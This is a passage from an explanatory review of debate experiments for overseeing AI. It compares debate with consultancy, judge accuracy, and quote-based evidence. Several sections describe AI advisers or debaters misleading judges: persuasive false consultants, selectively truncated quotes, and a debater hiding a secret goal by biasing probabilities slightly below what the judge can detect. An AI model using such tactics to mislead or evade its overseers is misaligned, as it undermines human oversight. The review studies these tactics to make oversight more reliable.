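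The ten-point advantage over consultancy is uncertain. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.04). A rough 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from about zero to 20 points. That calculation treats every session as independent, although the same people judged many sessions and some questions came up more than once. When the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the *p*-value was 0.0487, still just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

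The two protocols also started at different times, which may have widened the gap. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed consultancy in June, and the group of participants changed in between. By the time regular feedback sessions started, participants had plenty of practice judging debates but were still learning to judge consultancies.

### Confidence and the judge's score

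A judge's score in this experiment depended on confidence as well as on being right:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. A judge loses almost no points for giving 99% to the correct answer but loses 6.6 for giving 99% to the wrong one, so a few confident mistakes can sharply lower an average.

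Judges scored an average of −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored higher on average by saying 50% at the start and stopping there. In debates, judges scored only slightly higher than they would have by doing this.

Judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. Michael and colleagues grouped final verdicts by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The gap averaged 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. Debate verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

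### GPT-4 in the debaters' place

The same people also judged 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4 argued. They were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies, so debate had no advantage here.

GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right in 87% of consultancies when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. Participants learned to ask it to summarise the whole story, because a summary might reveal the answer it was supposed to argue against. This made consultancy an unusually strong comparison for debate, since judges could often tell when the consultant was defending the wrong answer.

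GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. On the Pashkov question, the two copies of GPT-4 kept quoting the same line about disturbances near the United States, each as evidence for its own side.

Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that debate gets better and consultancy gets worse as the people or models arguing become more skilled. Their data support this only weakly, since neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the corresponding human result. They also note that better prompts might have improved GPT-4's performance. Khan and colleagues later found that, with a newer version of GPT-4, human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy.

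### What could explain the change?

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues, human debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Open-ended, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive student debaters |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Five minutes per judgement | Debaters' quotes only |
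| Judge's role | Read and choose | Read, then choose or abstain | Ask questions, give probabilities, decide when to stop |
| Debate compared with | The same story and quotes, without arguments | The same story and quotes, without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |

The 2023 result does not contradict the earlier ones, because the studies compared debate with different things. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotes. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed debaters are better than one adviser who may be lying. They did not test judges who saw both sides' quotes without the arguments, and such judges might also have done well.

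The most plausible reason that debate helped more in 2023 is that the judges couldn't see the story. They started near 50%, whereas the earlier judges, who could skim the text, were already right about two thirds of the time without help. Michael and colleagues suspect that the earlier judges learned more from skimming than from the arguments, and so paid little attention to them.

A longer exchange probably matters less. Adding rebuttals made no difference in 2022, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. But all these debates had a fixed length, so a debater could lie in the last turn without facing a reply. An open-ended debate, where the judge can always ask for another round, may discourage lying from the beginning, but none of these comparisons tested that.

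The judge's questions don't look essential either. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether human judges could question the AI debaters or only read a finished transcript. But human debaters may respond to questions more usefully than those models did. When Michael and colleagues piloted debates without input from judges, the judges stayed confused about basic points, and debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated the strength of their case.

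The effect of debater skill is harder to assess. The GPT-4 sessions kept the hidden story and the judge's questions but showed no advantage for debate, so those two features aren't enough by themselves to make debate help. But the freelance writers in 2022 were reasonably skilled, and the 2023 experiment changed the judges as well as the debaters. Its judges may have been better at judging because they were debaters themselves, learned the correct answer after every session and met to discuss what had gone wrong.

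Michael and colleagues also changed the questions. They used only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, which probably left fewer of the arguable questions that had caused problems in the two-turn study. They also dropped questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the story. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by having the same debaters argue the same questions before some judges who can skim the story and others who can't.

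## Does the correct side win more often, and does its advantage grow?

Khan and colleagues used only AI models as debaters, so they could make a debater more skilled and run the same debate again, which is hard to do when people write the arguments. In debates about QuALITY stories that the judges could not read, the correct side won about three quarters of the time with an AI judge and nearly nine tenths of the time with human judges. With AI judges, the correct side's advantage was larger when the debaters were more persuasive.

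### Stories, questions and debaters

The debates followed the three-round protocol described earlier, and transcripts could be up to 900 words long. As instructed, debaters introduced the story and made their case in round one, attacked the opponent's case in round two and answered the opponent's criticism in round three. They planned each argument in notes that neither the opponent nor the judge could see.

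Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and that most hurried readers had got wrong. They used 291 of these for a tournament between debaters and another 400 for debates between copies of the same debater. The main test with human judges used only 47, because someone who had judged one question about a story knew too much to judge another.

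The tournament had 20 debaters built from four 2023 models: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. To get several skill levels from one model, the researchers used best-of-N. In best-of-16, for example, the debater writes 16 drafts of an argument. A scoring model that hasn't read the story sees each draft next to a stock reply, in which the opponent insists on being right, and estimates how likely the draft's answer is to be correct. The debater then uses the draft with the highest estimate.

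GPT-4-Turbo was both the scoring model and the main judge, so debaters were in effect practising on a copy of the judge. The procedure doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. Some debaters also used a critic model that had read the story and suggested improvements, but this helped less than generating more drafts.

### Win rates and ratings

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater's win rate depends partly on which answers it gets. Khan and colleagues therefore had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping answers the second time, and averaged the results. Suppose debater X beats debater Y 80% of the time when X has the correct answer and 50% of the time when X has the wrong one. X wins 65% of the time on average, so X is the more persuasive debater.

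Twenty debaters make 190 possible pairs, too many to run cheaply. The tournament instead matched debaters with similar records over four rounds, which made 40 pairings. To compare debaters who never met, the researchers converted win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected win rate of the first is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁) ÷ 400))

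A computer searches for the ratings whose expected win rates come closest to the observed ones. Expected win rates depend only on the differences between ratings, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1 without best-of-N to zero.

| Rating lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A lead of 200 points gives an expected win rate of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−200 ÷ 400)), or about 76%. In one tournament pairing, GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 won 77% of its debates against the same model with a single draft, which corresponds to a lead of about 214 points.

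A debater's overall rating measures how persuasive it is, but not whether it is more persuasive when it is right. To measure this, Khan and colleagues gave each debater two further ratings, one for debates in which it argued for the correct answer and one for debates in which it argued for the wrong one. The correct side's advantage is the first rating minus the second.

This difference in ratings also predicts how often the judge is right when a model debates a copy of itself. The judge is right exactly when the copy defending the correct answer wins, so judge accuracy equals the correct side's win rate. If a model's rating is 200 points higher when it defends the correct answer than when it defends the wrong one, the judge should be right in about 76% of these debates.

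The following invented figures show why the two ratings have to be separate:

| Debater | Rating with correct answer | Rating with wrong answer | Advantage of the correct side | Expected judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| Improved mostly when correct | 330 | 70 | 260 | 82% |
| Improved mostly when wrong | 270 | 130 | 140 | 69% |

Both improved debaters gained 100 points on average and got better at defending wrong answers, but one makes the judge more accurate and the other less accurate. Experimenters can't tell them apart from win rates alone, so they need questions with known answers.

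### How often the correct side won

In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 played the debaters and the consultants.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

On the rating scale, 76% corresponds to an advantage of nearly 200 points for the correct side, and 88% to about 350.

The AI judge's scores come from the same 47 questions as the human test, so each could easily be off by six or seven points by chance. The 22-point difference between debate and consultancy is too large to explain that way, and debate also beat consultancy on the larger set of 400 questions with every AI judge the researchers tried. But the size of the benefit depended heavily on the judge. According to Valentine, one of the paper's authors, debate did far better than the baselines in the main comparison when GPT-4-Turbo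 was judging, helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The human figures come from 953 verdicts by 21 paid judges. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and dropped those who often disagreed with the others or explained their decisions poorly. They chose not to select judges by accuracy, because that would be impossible on questions without known answers. Judges learned the correct answers during training, which used easier questions about magazine articles, but not during the test.

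Debate beat consultancy whether judges read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) or questioned the models (*p* = 0.048). It also did better in every earlier trial that compared the two, when the researchers were still changing the prompts, word limits and debater models. Judges' accuracy varied less after debates than after consultancies, mainly because some judges were much better than others at catching a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. Excluding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy after debates to 94%.

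### More persuasive debaters

In the tournament, models had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and the difference tended to be larger for models with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each of the 20 debaters argue against a copy of itself on the 400 questions not used in the tournament. Judge accuracy rose with the debater's tournament rating. This matters because a company could train models to win debates without knowing any correct answers. If models that got better at winning also led judges to the correct answer more often, such training would make the judges' verdicts more reliable.

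The researchers also gave the same transcripts to Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, because the debaters might have learned to make arguments that work only on GPT-4-Turbo, which both scored their drafts and judged the debates. These two judges were less accurate overall, but they too were more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

It is harder to tell whether persuasiveness itself was responsible. The best predictor of a debater's rating was its underlying model, and GPT-4-Turbo both reads and argues better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. A better reader finds more of the relevant passages, which probably helps the side that has more of them. Best-of-N partly avoids this problem because it changes which argument the judge sees without changing the model that read the story.

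The results for best-of-N alone are positive but limited. Among versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo that differed in the number of drafts, accuracy rose with win rate. For GPT-4-Turbo, persuasiveness stopped improving at about 16 drafts. The 16-draft and 32-draft versions nearly tied in the tournament, though the researchers had also made the 32 drafts more random, which may have made some of them worse. When they replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, accuracy was lower and less closely linked to debater skill. So the gain depended partly on choosing drafts with a model whose preferences matched the judge's.

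The evidence from human judges is even more limited. Khan and colleagues had people judge two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Accuracy was lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, which supports the general trend. But AI judges had rated one of the weak debaters 139 points above the other, and human accuracy was almost the same for both, so people and AI judges evidently find different things persuasive.

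The human experiments also don't show that best-of-N made a difference. With GPT-4 debaters, accuracy was between 86% and 92% in every experiment, including an early one without best-of-N. Each experiment used different questions, which could hide a small effect. People's verdicts do support the claim that debates between much weaker models are less useful, which is more modest than the claim in the paper's title.

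### Why the same method made consultants worse for the judge

Khan and colleagues also applied best-of-N to consultants, and judge accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Part of the reason is that accuracy falls when judges' belief in false consultants rises more than their belief in truthful ones. Suppose a judge believes a truthful consultant 90% of the time and a false one 70% of the time. The judge is then right about truthful consultants 90% of the time and about false ones 30% of the time, for an average accuracy of 60%. If best-of-N raises the rates of belief to 92% and 80%, accuracy falls to the average of 92% and 20%, or 56%.

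More generally, if an adviser's average win rate over both assignments is *W*, and *W* is at least 50%, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 150% − *W*. For example, if an adviser wins 80% of the time, accuracy can be at most 70%. This limit holds for any judge and any subject, so sufficiently persuasive consultants must make the judge less accurate.

Debate has no such cap, because every debate has one winner. If both sides draw 16 drafts, the wrong answer's chances increase only if its arguments improve more than the correct answer's do. The judge's accuracy can therefore rise even as lies become more convincing, as in the second row of the invented table above.

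This explains why accuracy can rise, but not why it did. For the consultants, Khan and colleagues suggest that because companies train their models to be honest, the models already argue well for correct answers but weakly for wrong ones. Generating many drafts would therefore help the wrong side more, by giving the model more chances to produce a deceptive argument that works. Consistent with this, the scoring model's estimates varied much more between drafts for the wrong answer than for the correct one.

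The wrong side has the same extra room for improvement in a debate, yet it lost ground to the correct side. A plausible reason is that its opponent has read the story and can quote whatever even its best drafts leave out. The scoring model's estimates fit this explanation, since they rose for the correct side and fell for the wrong side over successive rounds. But adding rounds did not make the final judge more accurate, so rebuttal may not be the whole explanation.

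The models' honesty training also raises a doubt about the basic result. The correct side may win because these models lie poorly rather than because truth is easier to defend. If that were the only reason, best-of-N should have narrowed the advantage by discarding unconvincing lies, but it didn't. Still, choosing among drafts from a model trained to be honest is a weak substitute for testing a model that is skilled at deceiving and willing to do it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for deceptive models.

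Later work has only partly reproduced the contrast between debate and consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that more skilled debaters made the judge more accurate, but found no apparent relationship between consultants' skill and the judge's accuracy.

### The dispute over the abstract

According to the original abstract, debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". When the researchers discussed the paper online, a reader who liked it objected that this claim was too general, because they had tested one dataset, with judges who lacked the story but were otherwise about as capable as the debaters. A future overseer may also be less intelligent than the AI. The reader had heard of negative results on other tasks, and thought people should understand the result as one case the researchers had found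 where debate works well, rather than as a success on a task they had simply picked.

Valentine agreed that the abstract needed more caveats. He confirmed that the team had early on tried several other tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, and had failed to improve on the judge's own answers. The paper describes these attempts in an appendix. He did not consider them strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on them and had not trained any models. He also thought GPT-4 was about the weakest model that could judge a debate sensibly, which left no stronger model to act as a debater.

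He also described a test that researchers could run once a model much better than GPT-4 existed. The new model would debate before a GPT-4 judge on problems it solved far more often than GPT-4 did. If GPT-4 did no better with the debates than alone, he would think less of debate.

The 25 July 2024 version of the paper addresses both complaints about scope. Its abstract limits the finding to "the QuALITY comprehension task" and adds that the judges are "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. The conference proceedings still carry the original wording.

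Another reader suggested changing "leads to more truthful answers" in the title to "led", because people who read only the title would take it as a general law. The first critic thought the title was acceptable, since a title has little room for caveats, and the researchers kept it. But the title goes further than the evidence. Valentine himself pointed out that they had tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY, and he hoped others would test it elsewhere. He also thought the link might not hold if human debaters knew the judge was an AI and looked for odd strategies to exploit it.

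### A replication and later tests

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran the basic comparison with the researchers' published code. GPT-4-Turbo played every role on 40 questions, without best-of-N. The experiment took about four hours and cost around $60.

| What the judge had | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 40% |
| A false adviser | 32.5% |
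| A truthful adviser | 97.5% |
| A debate | 82.5% |
| A debate with questions from the judge | 75% |
| The full story | 85% |

The two consultancy figures average 65%, although Fleming's own table gives 57.5%. Debate did considerably better than either figure. The judge's 82.5% accuracy with debate was nearly as high as when it could read the story, but this could be luck, since with 40 questions the 95% interval is roughly 68% to 91%.

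The replication shows that someone outside the original team can reproduce the main result cheaply. It is not an independent test of the idea, because it used the same code, dataset and model family, and one of the original researchers answered technical questions. It also did not test whether the correct side's advantage grows with skill, since all the debaters were equally skilled. Its 82.5% without best-of-N is higher than the 76% that Khan and colleagues reported with 16 drafts, but with so few questions the difference means little. Fleming had hoped to use a Llama model without any honesty training, which would have addressed the doubt about whether the debaters were just poor liars, but could not get it to work in time.

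Kenton and colleagues tested on other tasks whether the correct side's advantage grows, using the same kind of separate ratings for each side. Stronger debaters tended to make the judge more accurate, but only slightly. The pattern was clearest where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On tasks where the judge saw everything, debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and judge accuracy varied less with it. They concluded that the earlier finding might not extend reliably beyond QuALITY.

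Later results are mixed, both on whether debate helps and on whether the correct side's advantage grows. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that a protocol in which advisers try to settle their disagreement beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a benefit for people only, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* finds one for AI judges as well. The latter also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI. But in all four games, the overseer succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

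## Is it the evidence or the argument that helps the judge?

In a debate about a hidden story, the judge reads passages from the story and the debaters' claims about what those passages mean. Judges may do better with two debaters than with one adviser because they see more of the relevant text, or because each debater exposes the other's errors, as Irving and colleagues expected. The difference matters because many hard questions have no text to quote. The evidence from the reading tests mostly favours the explanation that judges see more of the text.

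### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the transcript. In one version debaters could only present quotes, in another they could only write arguments, and in a third they did both as usual. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, and the debaters used best-of-16 sampling. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. This was also true in consultancy.

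The low score for arguments alone is unsurprising, since without quotes the wrong side can make up a plot. More surprisingly, adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy. Khan and colleagues conclude that prose of any kind helps the wrong side more than the right one. This may be because a passage that supports the correct answer often needs little explanation, while a passage that only seems to support the wrong answer needs a persuasive interpretation. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because transcripts with arguments are more natural to read and closer to how people use language models. Human judges in the earlier one-turn debates of Parrish and colleagues also did best with quotes and no arguments.

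In the quotes-only version, each debater still read the whole story and picked the passages that best supported its answer, so the judge saw two opposed selections. The result shows only that this judge did better without the debaters' commentary, not that debate is unnecessary.

Other findings from the same study also suggest that the quotes help the judge. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, and weaker debaters invented quotes more often. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotes.

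The researchers also read every transcript after which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 67% of these debates, the correct side had chosen its quotes poorly. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, and the debater never used it. An invalid leap of logic by the judge played a part in only 2%. But in 26%, the correct side had failed to respond adequately to its opponent, so replies were not irrelevant. (The percentages overlap because one mistake could have several causes.)

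### Up to six rounds

Debaters in this protocol can't respond to each other in the first round, because they write at the same time. If criticism is what helps the judge, accuracy should rise from the second round onwards. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round, apparently because it could not weigh a long exchange. They still used three rounds in their main experiments, since a debater needs at least that many to attack the opponent's case and then defend its own.

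In consultancy, accuracy rose overall with more rounds, and both truthful and false consultants became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

Because accuracy does not rise in later rounds, they also infer that the wrong side must become more persuasive. This doesn't follow, because later rounds may add nothing useful. The scoring model's falling estimates for the wrong side also count against that inference, though the model compared each draft with a stock reply rather than a real one.

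This test used only AI judges, and people may get more from a longer exchange. None of the 16 judges in the survey said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and seven said more than three rounds would be useful.

### Two advisers who never see each other's arguments

Double consultancy, where the two advisers never see each other's case, tests more directly whether replies matter. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared it with debate and two other protocols on 433 questions from QuALITY. The researchers trained the debaters and advisers, versions of Meta's small Llama 3 8B model, to persuade the judge. They trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts.

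| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | An adviser for each answer, in separate sessions whose results are averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both advisers in one transcript, without replies | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
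| Debate | Both debaters in one transcript, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

A question counts as easier if an early version of the debater chose to defend the correct answer when given the choice. It did so 66% of the time.

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points. Four of these appear once the judge has heard a case for each answer, even in separate sessions, and three more appear when the judge can compare the two cases directly. That leaves about two points for the replies.

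Even those two points may come from differences in training, because the researchers trained the debaters in debates and the advisers in single consultancy. They also trained models for one-turn debates, in which nobody can reply and the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy. In the second half of training, the judge was still more accurate with models trained to debate, so different training can produce a gap without any replies. It could also explain why debate's lead over double consultancy is almost four points on the harder questions and close to zero on the easier ones, although replies may matter more when the evidence is less clear.

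One-turn and two-turn debates led to equal accuracy. The researchers suggest that either the debaters fail to refute each other in any meaningful way or the judge does not benefit from reading their refutations, and the result fits both explanations.

One of their transcripts supports the first reading. The debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling together to colonise new planets or to make money. In the second turn, each dismisses the other's case as "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. The debater arguing for money then quotes the grandfather complaining about the family's vehicle, "They never were any good", and treats this as disappointment with an investment. Neither reply helps the judge much. A larger model might do better, but Khan and colleagues also found missing or weak replies among the mistakes in debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo.

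Parrish and colleagues' results fit the second reading better. Their judges did no better even though most rebuttals clearly answered the opposing argument. But those judges could consult the story, so they needed the rebuttals less. An experimenter could separate the two readings by showing the same judge strong and weak rebuttals to the same argument.

Evidence and refutation also overlap. In the debate about why the spy Pashkov sells weapons, the judge leaned towards the wrong answer until the opponent refuted it by quoting another passage, the scene with the planted invoice. A debater's advantage over an adviser in double consultancy is that it can choose its next passage after seeing the opponent's claim. With the small models in this test, that advantage added at most a few points.

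### What an AI judge misses without the source

If the passages help the judge more than the arguments do, any judge, however capable, should miss a lot without them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work for a company called Hosho, measured this outside debate in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They asked AI judges to find errors in text with and without the material the text was supposed to follow.

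In one case, a user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a house. An AI system found three relevant passages but replied that they did not contain enough information to give a figure, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts, but noticed the error once it could read the passages.

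The researchers then gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Without the documents, the most expensive judge did little better than the cheapest, though it cost 10 to 17 times as much.

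However, judges could find almost as many errors without the whole source. In a separate test on answers with marked errors, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set beforehand. The figures also depend on a small language model, which decided whether each of the judge's complaints matched a marked error.

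This is encouraging for debate, where the judge also sees only a small part of the text. But the sentences in this test were the ones closest to the claim, whether they supported or contradicted it. Debaters choose passages to win, and the one defending the wrong answer has good reason to leave out a sentence that would expose the error. The choice of text made a large difference in another test by Kumar and colleagues, where the judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source and 20.9 with a source taken from a different item.

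### How true evidence can mislead

A verified quote can mislead when the debater leaves out what comes next. In the invented story about Orla and the landing beacon, one debater quotes her complaint about eleven months of unpaid wages. If her next sentence were "I'd do the job for nothing," the quote would still pass the check, and the judge would still take it as a sign of resentment. A debater can also mislead by quoting a character's mistaken belief as if it were a fact in the story.

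The choice of quotes can mislead the judge even when every quote is fair in context. Suppose a story contains ten relevant passages, eight supporting the correct answer and two supporting the wrong one. If each debater quotes two, the judge sees an even split. Further rounds might show that one debater has run out of passages, but only if the other finds its remaining ones and the judge notices that the first is repeating quotes.

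A single adviser can show the judge only the two misleading passages. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from the adviser. In a debate the opponent can supply that evidence, which is probably a large part of why hearing both sides helps. But the opponent has to find the right passage, and the most common problem in debates that ended in a wrong verdict was that the correct side gave poor quotes.

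Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a subtler case in which the judge reaches the correct verdict. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The debater arguing that it is unsafe also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the debate is not about the cause. There may be many honest ways to win, and this debater can choose one that uses evidence of neglected maintenance.

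Holland and colleagues describe the debater as maximising Φ + λΨ. Here Φ measures success at the task, such as winning the debate, Ψ measures progress towards a hidden goal, and λ is how much the debater cares about that goal. They call a strategy admissible if its expected Φ is above some threshold. The danger is that several strategies may be admissible, leaving the debater free to pick the one with the highest Ψ. In their main example, Ψ is how many bits of information the transcript gives the judge about a fact outside the question.

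They apply this to a theoretical form of debate about a long computation with random steps. At each step, one debater states the probability of the next outcome, and the other can challenge it. The judge settles a challenge by sampling that step repeatedly. Since samples are noisy, the judge has to tolerate small errors. The first debater can therefore add a small amount Δ to every probability if the hidden fact is true and subtract Δ if it is false.

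If the bias Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), the debater's chance of winning barely changes. Here *d* is at least 150 and depends on how strongly small errors affect the result of the computation. Over *T* steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the transcript has fully revealed the hidden fact. Checking each step separately won't stop this leak, but it is slow. With *d* at 150, Δ must stay below 1/2,400 to have so little effect, so Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps.

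Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over the last *W* steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a consistent bias, so the judge can detect a bias of about 1/(*d*√*W*). Catching biases below 1/(16*d*) requires a window longer than 256 steps, which means more work for the judge.

The paper contains no experiment and does not explain wrong verdicts. Its measure counts what a judge could learn from the transcript, whether or not the judge notices. The paper is relevant to the tests because judge accuracy would be perfect in the bridge debate even if the judge formed a false belief about the cause.

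### Letting the judge check a few claims

A small experiment in 2026 found that one obvious safeguard, letting the judge check some claims against the source, can make verdicts worse. The experimenter had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, for a total of 318 three-round debates.

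The judges were another copy of the same model and a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. Neither could read the descriptions, but after reading a debate they could ask a limited number of questions about its factual claims. Another copy of the larger model, which had the descriptions, answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judges saw the same debates under each question limit.

| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong side wins, larger judge | Wrong side wins, smaller judge |
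|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With up to 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, but that test covered only 39 debates.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these involved a misleading answer from the checking model. The judge would check something the correct side had said, and the model would reject it over a detail. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether it was disputed. The model answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", and the judge then lost confidence in a claim that was essentially true.

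The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of its reversals, it checked a true but irrelevant claim from the wrong side, then gave that side credit for being right. A verified but irrelevant quote can have the same effect.

A better checking model would probably prevent many of the larger judge's errors. The test may also have been easy. The larger judge was right 98% of the time before any checks, and the experimenter did not report how well it could guess without a debate. The result is best taken as a warning that confirming one claim out of many helps only if the answer depends on that claim. A judge who doesn't know the source may not be able to tell which claims matter.

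### Questions whose evidence cannot be quoted

Even in stories, some answers are hard to support with a quote. Khan and colleagues found that this contributed to the error in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, and that in 14% the correct answer required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. They limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, and they expect useful versions of debate to need such evidence. In mathematics it might come from a simulator, and in physics from experimental data. A debate about a scientific question may need far more evidence than a short story contains, and a model may know things from its training that it cannot trace to a source.

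In Bowman's example of choosing a molecule for a new drug, both debaters could quote real papers accurately and still disagree about what the papers together imply. Checking the quotes against the papers would not settle that. A debate could still help if the debaters narrowed their disagreement to a step the judge can check, as in the 2018 example of counting primes. The reading tests provide little evidence on whether this works, because their judges weighed whole transcripts and got most of the benefit from seeing passages chosen by both sides.

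The poor result for arguments alone doesn't show that arguments fail on every task. A judge who cannot see the story needs quotes to check what a debater claims about it. But when the judge can see a whole maths problem or computer program, they can test an objection against it, even if they would not have found the error alone.

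## Does debate still help when the judge lacks skill rather than the source?

Researchers have also tested debate with a skill gap, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at solving the problem. This is closer to the position of a person supervising a much more capable model, since that person could have every document and still be unable to follow the model's reasoning. In these tests, judges usually do better with debate than with a single adviser, but not reliably better than when working alone. The clearest gains come from a cooperative version in which a critic checks a proposed answer and is free to agree with it.

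### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question one correct and one wrong answer. In three datasets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a science question. The judge saw everything in another five, which covered school maths, formal logic, general knowledge, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth had college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

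A question in the logic dataset lists premises, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a statement about Fae follows. The two candidate answers are chains of reasoning. The researchers made the wrong one by swapping "is" and "is not".

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's small Gemma 7B. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference was statistically significant for questions with images. The comparison with a judge who answers alone was less favourable:

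| Judge | Debate compared with no help, text hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images, and there debate made no clear difference (*p* = 0.11).

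Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no skill gap because the debaters were copies of it. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 slightly or not at all. GPT-3.5's improvement is weak evidence by itself, since a *p*-value of 0.037 is not unusual when researchers make several comparisons.

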